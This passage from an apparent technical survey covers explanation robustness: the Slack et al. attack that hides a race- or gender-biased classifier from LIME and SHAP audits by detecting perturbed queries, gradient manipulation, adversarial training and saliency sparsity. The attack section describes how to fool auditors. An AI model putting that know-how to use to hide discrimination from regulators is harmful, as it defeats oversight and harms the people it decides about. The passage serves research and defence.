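Here f is the biased model and ψ is a harmless one. Slack and colleagues perturbed real records the way LIME or SHAP does, then trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to tell the perturbed records from the real ones.

The tests used data on 6,172 criminal defendants (COMPAS), 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased model used only race for the first two datasets and only gender for the third. The harmless model used one unrelated feature. The table shows how often the attack removed the sensitive feature from first place in the explanation, and how often the combined model made the same prediction as the biased one on real test records.

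| Data | LIME fooled | Agreement with biased model | SHAP fooled | Agreement with biased model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the attack and 0 afterwards, while the unrelated feature went from 0 to 0.42. SHAP is harder to fool, probably because its queries look more like real records and the random forest mistakes them for real ones more often. When the harmless model used two unrelated features, the attack removed race as the top-ranked feature in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of the communities. SHAP's attributions must add up to a fixed total, and they tend to spread over several features when no single one determines the output.

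The owner has to know which method the regulator will use, since a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. Changing the settings of either method hardly helped the regulator. *SHLIME* (2025) looks for ways to defend against the attack. A regulator with real records can also do a simpler check by comparing the decisions for different groups. This would reveal the bias even if the explanation did not, because the combined model still discriminates on real records.

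*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that gradient explanations have the same weakness. If two features, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every real record, the models x₁, x₂ and 100x₁ − 99x₂ make identical predictions on those records, but their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (100, −99). The data fix the slope only in directions in which real records vary, so the model's owner can freely choose the slope in every other direction.

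### Is the explanation wrong?

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility of these explanations to the network, not to the methods that produce the saliency maps. Perturbing the input changes how sensitive the network's output is to further tiny changes, and a saliency map correctly shows this.

This is right for the max function. At (0.49, 0.50), a tiny change to the first feature does nothing, as the gradient indicates. But the gradient at either point is a poor guide to what the decision rests on, because both features matter almost equally over any distance larger than 0.01. Similarly, a heatmap that jumps to another part of a scan after an invisible change may be faithful to the network but useless to a doctor deciding where to take a biopsy.

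The defence doesn't apply to LIME and SHAP in the experiments of Slack and colleagues. The explanations were supposed to describe decisions about real people but instead described how the model behaved on synthetic records.

In December 2025, Kiourti and colleagues proposed a way to separate the faults of an attribution method from those of the network. They object that the usual tests compare images that look alike to people but may get quite different scores from the network, and that a method shouldn't be penalized for explaining different outputs differently. Their measure therefore compares the attribution maps of images that are close to the original and get a similar score for the predicted class. To find such images, they trained a small image generator for each test image, which took 46 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and about three minutes for a chest X-ray.

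They then ranked attribution methods on a well-trained and a badly trained network for each of three datasets. Older measures ranked the methods differently on the two networks, while the new one gave the same order on both. This suggests that the new measure depends less on the quality of the network.

The measure doesn't fully separate the two kinds of fault. The max function has exactly the same output at both points, so the measure would treat the gradient's reversal as a fault, although the gradient is correct at both. The scores in the experiments were also only loosely similar, since they could differ by up to 5, more than three times the margin of the cat photograph in the earlier example. The objection is weak against Dombrowski and colleagues, because they held the network's whole output almost constant.

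Stability alone is also a poor goal, because an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable but uninformative. Kiourti and colleagues measured fidelity by removing randomly chosen groups of features and checking whether the change in output matched those features' attributions. In their tests, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated gradients were less stable but more faithful.

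### Training for stable explanations

If the fault lies in the network's curvature, training can reduce it. (This doesn't help against a dishonest owner, who controls the training.) Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, added a penalty to the ordinary loss:

loss(x) + λ · max over nearby x′ of s(IG(x, x′))

IG(x, x′) contains the integrated gradients of the loss along the path from x to x′, and s measures their overall size. If s adds up the attributions, completeness makes the sum equal to loss(x′) − loss(x). With λ = 1, the two loss(x) terms cancel, leaving the worst loss near x, which is what adversarial training minimises. Adversarial training therefore already gives some control over explanations. This control is weak because one feature's attribution can rise by 3 while another's falls by 3 without changing the sum. Chen and colleagues mainly use the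 sum of absolute values, which would be 6 in this case.

For a linear classifier, the two choices lead to the same training objective because the worst perturbation pushes every feature's contribution in the same direction, so none cancel. For deep networks, Chen and colleagues report that training with the penalty gave more stable attributions than adversarial training on all four of their image datasets, with similarly robust predictions. In their example of a flower photograph, only 0.1% of the 1,000 top-ranked pixels kept that status after an attack on an ordinary network, compared with about 60% for networks trained with the penalty. They also found that the penalty was still much larger than the ordinary loss when training ended, so the optimiser had not fully solved the problem. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) developed the approach further and also treats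 it as an extension of adversarial training.

Such penalties take a lot of computation because they require derivatives of derivatives. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (May 2026) proposed training with a larger learning rate instead, which takes much less computation. Gradient descent with large steps can't settle in a sharply curved region of the loss, so it tends to end where the loss is flat with respect to the weights. The first layer multiplies the input by weights, so a small change to the input acts much like a small change to those weights. A network that is flat in its weights should therefore be fairly flat in its inputs too. Mehrpanah and colleagues proved a version of this under idealised assumptions, including that training has nearly converged.

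They compared seven ways of training on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. Sensitivity measures how far an attack can turn the gradient map, so lower is better. A value of 0.61 means a turn of roughly 36 degrees, and 0.10 means about 6 degrees.

| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | Sensitivity | ViT accuracy | Sensitivity | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | none |
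| Smooth activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | none |
| Smooth activations swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 | none |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | about four times slower |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | extra forward and backward pass |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 | extra forward and backward pass |
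| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | none |

Training with the larger learning rate gives the same sensitivity as the gradient penalty and accuracy within a percentage point of it, using about a quarter of the computation. It is also more accurate than ordinary training, which suggests that the ordinary learning rate was too low. Networks whose learning rate has already been tuned may therefore gain less. Sensitivity varied a lot between images, and the researchers trained all the networks from scratch on a small dataset.

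Replacing the ResNet-50's activations with smooth ones after training made its maps perfectly stable but left it with 10% accuracy, the same as guessing among ten classes. Dombrowski and colleagues would use such a network only to compute the explanation, so its low accuracy wouldn't affect their predictions. But the result shows that a smoothed copy can behave very differently from the network it is supposed to explain.

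### Attention maps

Vision transformers offer another kind of explanation. They divide an image into patches and compute attention weights, which determine how much information each patch passes to the others. People often display these weights as a heatmap. The weights come from a softmax, so they add up to 1.

Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the remedies for gradient maps often fail for attention maps. How far an attacker can move an attention map depends on how concentrated the attention weights can become. If a layer with four patches can only produce weights close to 0.25 each, an attacker can change little. If it can put 0.97 on one patch, an attacker may be able to shift nearly all of that to another. A larger learning rate tends to produce larger learned parameters inside the attention layer, which allow more concentrated attention. Raising the learning rate to stabilise the gradient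 map can therefore make the attention map easier to manipulate.

When the researchers replaced softmax attention with a form whose weights don't have to add up to 1, the larger learning rate stabilised attention maps as well. The benefit depended heavily on the activation function, and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, worked well. However, a transformer with this kind of attention can't reuse the weights of pretrained models, so getting the more stable maps requires training the network from scratch.

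## Does training against perturbations give robust models and better explanations?

Adversarial training computes perturbations against a network during training and teaches it to classify the perturbed images correctly. This makes image classifiers much harder to fool, but they usually make more mistakes on ordinary images. It also changes the input gradient, so saliency maps become sharper and follow the outlines of objects. It is harder to establish whether these maps are also more faithful.

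### A minimum over a maximum

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem, of a kind that goes back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics around 1940:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with the maximum over all δ within the budget

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it lowers the worst loss near each image instead of the loss at the image itself. On CIFAR-10, one iteration works as follows:

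1. Take a batch of training images and start at a random point within 8/255 of each.
2. Run seven steps of PGD, each of size 2/255, against the current network. The parameters θ stay fixed.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images and its gradient with respect to θ. The perturbations now stay fixed.
4. Change θ slightly to lower this loss, then go on to the next batch.

Danskin's theorem justifies step 3, even though changing θ also changes which perturbation is the worst. At a maximum, a slight shift in δ has no first-order effect on the loss, so the gradient with respect to θ at the worst perturbation is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. The theorem requires a smooth function and an exact maximum. ReLU networks are not smooth and PGD may not find the exact maximum, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

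Training against a seven-step attack takes about eight times as much computation per iteration as ordinary training, because each attack step needs a forward and backward pass, and so does the update. The network must also be large enough. Small MNIST networks that were accurate after ordinary training gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. The largest CIFAR-10 runs have used 300 million different artificial images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*.

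Training with one attack step takes less compute than training with many, but the network can suddenly lose its resistance to multi-step attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), half the runs of a strong one-step method failed this way. An added safeguard prevented the failure in all four CIFAR-10 runs, and the networks reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. The only method in the comparison that did better uses many steps and takes several times as much compute.

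The TRADES variant lets the designer choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of images that the network gets wrong without an attack, and boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within the budget of a decision boundary. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% under attack, so its natural error was 12.7% and its boundary error about 41.5%. TRADES has a term for each part:

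L(x, y) + β · max D(p(x), p(x + δ))

Here p is the network's list of class probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second rewards stable answers and doesn't use the label. A larger β puts more weight on stability.

### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing can prove that an attack will fail, which adversarial training cannot. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If that label has probability p₁ under the noise and the runner-up has p₂, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)) can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.84 and p₂ = 0.16, R is about 0.5. Because the probabilities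 are estimated from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that this guarantee is tight and certified 49% of ImageNet images as correctly classified at a radius of 0.5. Spread evenly over an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a perturbation of that length changes each pixel value by only a third of a step on the 255-step scale. Gaussian noise also gives guarantees only for ℓ2 balls, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes.

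### How robust are the best models?

The RobustBench ranking uses AutoAttack to keep out defences that merely hinder gradient attacks, but it doesn't show how accurate the same networks would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) adds this comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models in the ranking. The last two columns of the table give the robust models' average difference in clean accuracy, in percentage points, from an ordinary network of exactly the same design (where a published figure exists) and from the best ordinary network of any design.

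| Dataset and budget | Most robust model, clean accuracy | Most robust model, robust accuracy | Average gap, same design | Average gap, best ordinary network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | −7.9 | −12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | −4.0 | −7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | −14.0 | −29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | −8.5 | −17.9 |

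CIFAR-100 has images the same size as CIFAR-10's but a hundred classes. The four most robust models all use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network's features after training.

Comparing robust models with ordinary networks of the same design is fairer than comparing them with the best ordinary networks, some of which learned from hundreds of millions of additional images. But the same-design comparison covers only 90 of the 186 models. No one has published accuracies for ordinarily trained versions of some of the very wide networks that robustness researchers favour, so Bunzel also computed gaps using related designs. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models also had extra training data, which may make the loss of accuracy from robust training look smaller than it is. This loss has shrunk over time, with robust ImageNet models from 2019 averaging 62.6% on clean images and those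 from 2024 averaging 77.4%.

The newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024, according to Bunzel. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) reports a higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 76.63%, without adversarial training. Its network consists of neurons that behave like coupled oscillators and start in random states, so the test used a version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws. But perturbations computed on an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced the network's accuracy to 70.59%. A transfer attack should find fewer adversarial examples than a white-box one, so the white-box test must have missed many. The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most about 70.6%, below the 75.28% of the MeanSparse model.

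Small gains in robustness can also look larger under weaker attacks. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, added a module to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that rescales its internal features. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 58.7% under 20 steps of PGD, but only from 44.3% to 47.3% under the stronger AutoAttack.

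Robustness also depends on the kind of change used in training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs overlaid with coloured geometric patterns. The networks became more resistant to patterns with new shapes but not to patterns with new colours.

### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that for some data, part of the loss of accuracy is unavoidable even with unlimited training examples. In a version of their example, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time. Each of 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and identifies the label 99.9% of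 the time.

An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can move the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03. They then look exactly like those of the other class. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. For any classifier, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the classifier's error on clean inputs is at most e, then

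robust accuracy ≤ e · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95 and 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%, because an attacked input from class +1 usually looks like a natural input from class −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong. To be right 99% of the time, a classifier must answer −1 for most of those natural inputs, so it must also answer −1 for the attacked ones.

Pang and colleagues objected in 2022 that the conflict comes from the definition of robustness. In the example, the attacked input is far more likely to belong to class −1, given all the information available to the classifier. Answering −1 counts as an error only because the corrupted-instance definition keeps the original label. They argued that a model shouldn't have to give the same output throughout a neighbourhood in which the correct probabilities change.

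The objection is right about the example but applies less to photographs. People still recognise most CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255, which suggests that the two goals are largely compatible for this dataset. However, those attacks were designed to fool a network, not human vision.

A shortage of data may explain part of the drop in accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) adds unlabelled inputs to adversarial training and teaches the robust model to reproduce an ordinary model's labels on them. MixedNUTS instead mixes the outputs of a robust and an ordinary classifier. Among the ℓ∞ models in VanillaBench, it comes closest to the best ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a gap of 4.3 percentage points. These methods reduce the drop in accuracy, but we can't tell from the remaining gaps how much of it is unavoidable.

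### Sharper saliency maps

Tsipras and colleagues also noticed that the input gradients of robust networks trace the outlines of objects, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Nielsen and colleagues report that others called this an "unexpected benefit" of adversarial training, since the training objective has no term for explanations.

In 2020, Chalasani and colleagues measured the effect with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. The index is 0 if every pixel has the same attribution and approaches 1 if one pixel out of many has all of it. For three features with attributions of 2, 1 and 0.5, the index is 0.29. If only the first is nonzero, it is 0.67, the maximum for three features.

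In March 2026, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi repeated the measurement in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, using 1,000 correctly classified test images per dataset. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Gini of gradient, ordinary | Gini of gradient, adversarial | Gini of integrated gradients, ordinary | Gini of integrated gradients, adversarial |
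| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Imagenette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Adversarial training concentrates the maps on fewer pixels in every case, but only slightly on Imagenette. The Imagenette network trained with a budget of just 1/255 and classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly, so it is a weak test of how robustness affects explanations.

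The maps also vary between robust networks. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), networks that differed only in their random seed gave noticeably different maps for the same image, as did networks trained with different budgets. The budget that gave clear maps for three of the images gave a noisy one for a fourth, and some maps highlighted irrelevant dark regions.

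### Alignment with the image

Etmann and colleagues offered an explanation in 2019, based on how closely the gradient g points in the same direction as the image x:

alignment = |x · g| / ‖g‖₂

For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, the score is w · x and the gradient is w. The alignment is |w · x| / ‖w‖₂, which is the ℓ2 distance from x to the decision boundary. Training that moves the boundary away from the images must therefore make the gradient resemble them more.

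The alignment no longer equals the distance to the boundary once the classifier has a constant term. In the three-feature example, the alignment is 0.9/2.29, or 0.39, but the boundary is only 0.13 away. For deep networks, the two only tend to be linked. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) describes the link as holding at least in some synthetic settings, and also shows less noisy maps for robust features that a network learned without labels.

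A gradient can also align with an image without highlighting the object. Like gradient times input, the product x · g gives more weight to bright pixels, so a gradient concentrated on the white background behind a black ball would align closely with the image.

### Robustness away from realistic images

Srinivas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2023. Photographs occupy a small part of the input space, often called the data manifold, and training examples give little information about how a network's output should change in directions that lead away from it. A robust network resists perturbations in those directions, so its gradient lies mostly along the manifold, where changes look like changes to a real picture.

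The earlier example of two features that are equal in every real record shows how this works. The three models in the table make identical predictions on real records. The last two columns give the largest output change an attacker can cause with a budget of 1.

| Model | Gradient | ℓ2 budget of 1 | ℓ∞ budget of 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100x₁ − 99x₂ | (100, −99) | 140.7 | 199 |
| x₁ | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
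| ½x₁ + ½x₂ | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 1 |

Either kind of adversarial training would rule out the first model, whose large gradient is almost unrelated to how real records vary. Training against ℓ2 perturbations favours the third, whose gradient points along the line on which all real records lie. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations does not favour either the second or the third over the other. Srinivas and colleagues' account therefore explains why the noise disappears, but not why ℓ∞ training should produce sparse maps.

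### The ℓ1 penalty

In October 2026, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, proved a theorem about this sparsity. The idea is easiest to see in a linear classifier. An ℓ∞ attack with budget ε can lower the score of the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training has to make

score − ε‖w‖₁

large on the training images. It therefore acts like a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which are also the entries of the input gradient. Statisticians have long used such ℓ1 penalties to set unimportant weights to zero.

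Suppose the second feature is always half the first, so both carry the same information. For the input (1, 0.5), the weights (2, 0) and (1.6, 0.8) both give a score of 2. The ℓ1 norm is 2 for the first pair and 2.4 for the second, so an ℓ1 penalty favors using one feature. The ℓ2 norm is 2 for the first pair and 1.79 for the second, so an ℓ2 penalty favors spreading the weight over both.

Lunk and colleagues extended this to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They let the number of training examples and hidden units grow without limit, while the attack budget ε and the weight decay λ shrink to zero and their ratio λ/ε approaches a fixed positive number α. Under these conditions, a sequence of trained networks has a subsequence that converges to a classifier f with the lowest possible average loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, f minimises

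average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α · complexity of f

The complexity term is the smallest weight decay penalty with which an infinitely wide network could represent f. For a linear classifier, the expression reduces to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. In the two-feature example, the minimum stays at the sparse solution (2, 0) for α ≤ 1. With a larger α, the second feature also gets some weight.

The theorem covers only two classes, one hidden layer and a perturbation budget that shrinks to zero, whereas real networks are deep and train at a fixed budget such as 8/255. Its training objective matches standard adversarial training only for certain loss functions. It also assumes that data can appear anywhere in the input space, the opposite of the assumption behind the manifold account.

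A further limitation is that the ℓ1 term matters only if several classifiers share the lowest average loss. With cross-entropy, that loss is strictly convex in the classifier's output, so under the theorem's assumptions only one function can reach the minimum and the ℓ1 term has no effect. With the absolute loss |f(x) − y|, the minimizing classifiers can differ only where both classes are equally likely, as in one region of the artificial dataset that Lunk and colleagues use as an illustration. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the penalty at a fixed budget therefore explains the sparsity better than the limiting case does.

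The experiments support the idea that the penalty makes gradients sparse. Training with larger perturbation budgets gave gradients with a smaller ℓ1 norm and more entries near zero, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Shrinking every entry equally can also push more of them below a fixed threshold, but the Hoyer measure of sparsity, which ignores the gradient's overall size, rose as well. It did not rise under ℓ2 adversarial training or with more weight decay, as one would expect if the ℓ∞ norm causes the sparsity.

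### Is a sharper map more faithful?

*EvalAttAI* (2023) distinguishes between explanations that look plausible, which robust models are known to produce, and explanations that are faithful, which is hard to measure. A sharp outline is weak evidence of faithfulness because an edge detector also outlines objects, even though it makes no decisions.

Randomisation checks, introduced by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, address this problem. They replace a network's learned parameters with random ones and compute the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend on what the network learned. According to *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the plain gradient and Grad-CAM are the only gradient-based methods that pass. The checks can expose a bad attribution method, but passing them doesn't show that a robust network's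 gradient is a better explanation than an ordinary network's, since both are the true gradients of their own networks.

Bhusal and colleagues tested faithfulness with the pixel-removal test ROAD, in which a higher score means performance falls faster. The last column adds their own method, feature-map smoothing, which blurs the features after the network's first block, passes them through a small learned layer, and adds the result to the original features during both training and use.

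| Dataset and attribution | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained with smoothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST, gradient | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Imagenette, gradient | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Imagenette, integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

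Adversarial training raised the score in three of six cases, left it unchanged in one and lowered it slightly in two. On Fashion-MNIST, the gradient maps became much sparser but no more faithful by this test. The gains are hard to interpret because the columns describe different networks, and one network may be more sensitive than another to missing pixels, whichever pixels are removed. Removing random pixels from each network's inputs would show how much of the difference comes from this sensitivity.

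They also found that adversarial training makes maps steadier under random noise but less stable relative to the output. They measured stability relative to the output by dividing the change in the map by the change in the class scores, so a lower ratio is better. Adversarial training raised this ratio from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST. Smoothing lowered the Fashion-MNIST ratio to 11.77 but hardly changed the CIFAR-10 ratio. Part of the rise may come from the measure itself, because a robust network's scores should change less under a perturbation, which raises the ratio.

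### What people think of the maps

The same team asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps for 20 images. Each image came with unlabeled maps from the three kinds of network, in random order. The students scored each map from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

| | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | With smoothing |
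| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enough information | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |

In a direct comparison, 58% of participants found the smoothed network's map easiest to understand, 27% the adversarially trained network's, and 15% the ordinary network's. Some described the adversarially trained network's maps as sharp but incomplete.

The study measured how convincing the maps were, but did not test whether they helped anyone predict what a network would do. The students trusted the ordinary networks' maps least, although those networks are about ten percentage points more accurate on clean images from the same datasets. Clearer maps could therefore lead people to trust the less accurate model.

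### Training a network to look at the object

If robust networks don't always rely on the right features, training could require them to. Chen and colleagues combine adversarial training with penalties on Grad-CAM maps. One penalty keeps the map stable under attack. Another compares the map with a greyscale copy of the image, which they use as the target because hand-drawn outlines of objects are expensive.

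They tested the method on eight image collections, four of them from wildlife cameras. At a perturbation budget of 0.02 (about 5/255), the accuracy of models trained with it ranged from 42% to 98%, compared with 4% to 39% for ordinary training. They didn't compare it with plain adversarial training using PGD, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the explanation penalties contributed to this robustness.

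The results for explanations were mixed. In seven of the eight collections, removing the highlighted region lowered the predicted probability more than it did with ordinary training, which is an improvement. But keeping only that region preserved the prediction less well than with ordinary training, also in seven of the eight. The highlighted parts therefore mattered to the network but were often not enough to produce its decision.

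The greyscale target is also questionable because it rewards a map for having high values where the picture is bright, whether or not the network uses those pixels. For a black cat on snow, the target highlights the snow. The penalty can therefore make maps resemble photographs without making them more faithful.

### Which model does the map explain?

A robust network's map explains the robust network's decisions, not those of the ordinary network it might replace. In the earlier example with two measurements, the most accurate rule relies mainly on the second, fragile measurement, while a robust rule uses only the first. The robust rule's gradient is sparse, easy to read and faithful to that rule, but it would leave out the measurement that matters most to the accurate rule.

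The ordinary and robust networks may also make different decisions. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary and adversarially trained networks of Bhusal and colleagues differ in accuracy by 10.4 percentage points, so they must label at least 10.4% of the test images differently. For those images, the robust network's map explains an answer that the ordinary network did not give. Anyone who wants to use the clearer maps as explanations therefore has to use the robust network for the decisions too, and accept more errors. On ImageNet, the error rate of robust networks is on average 8.5 percentage points higher than that of ordinary networks of the same design.
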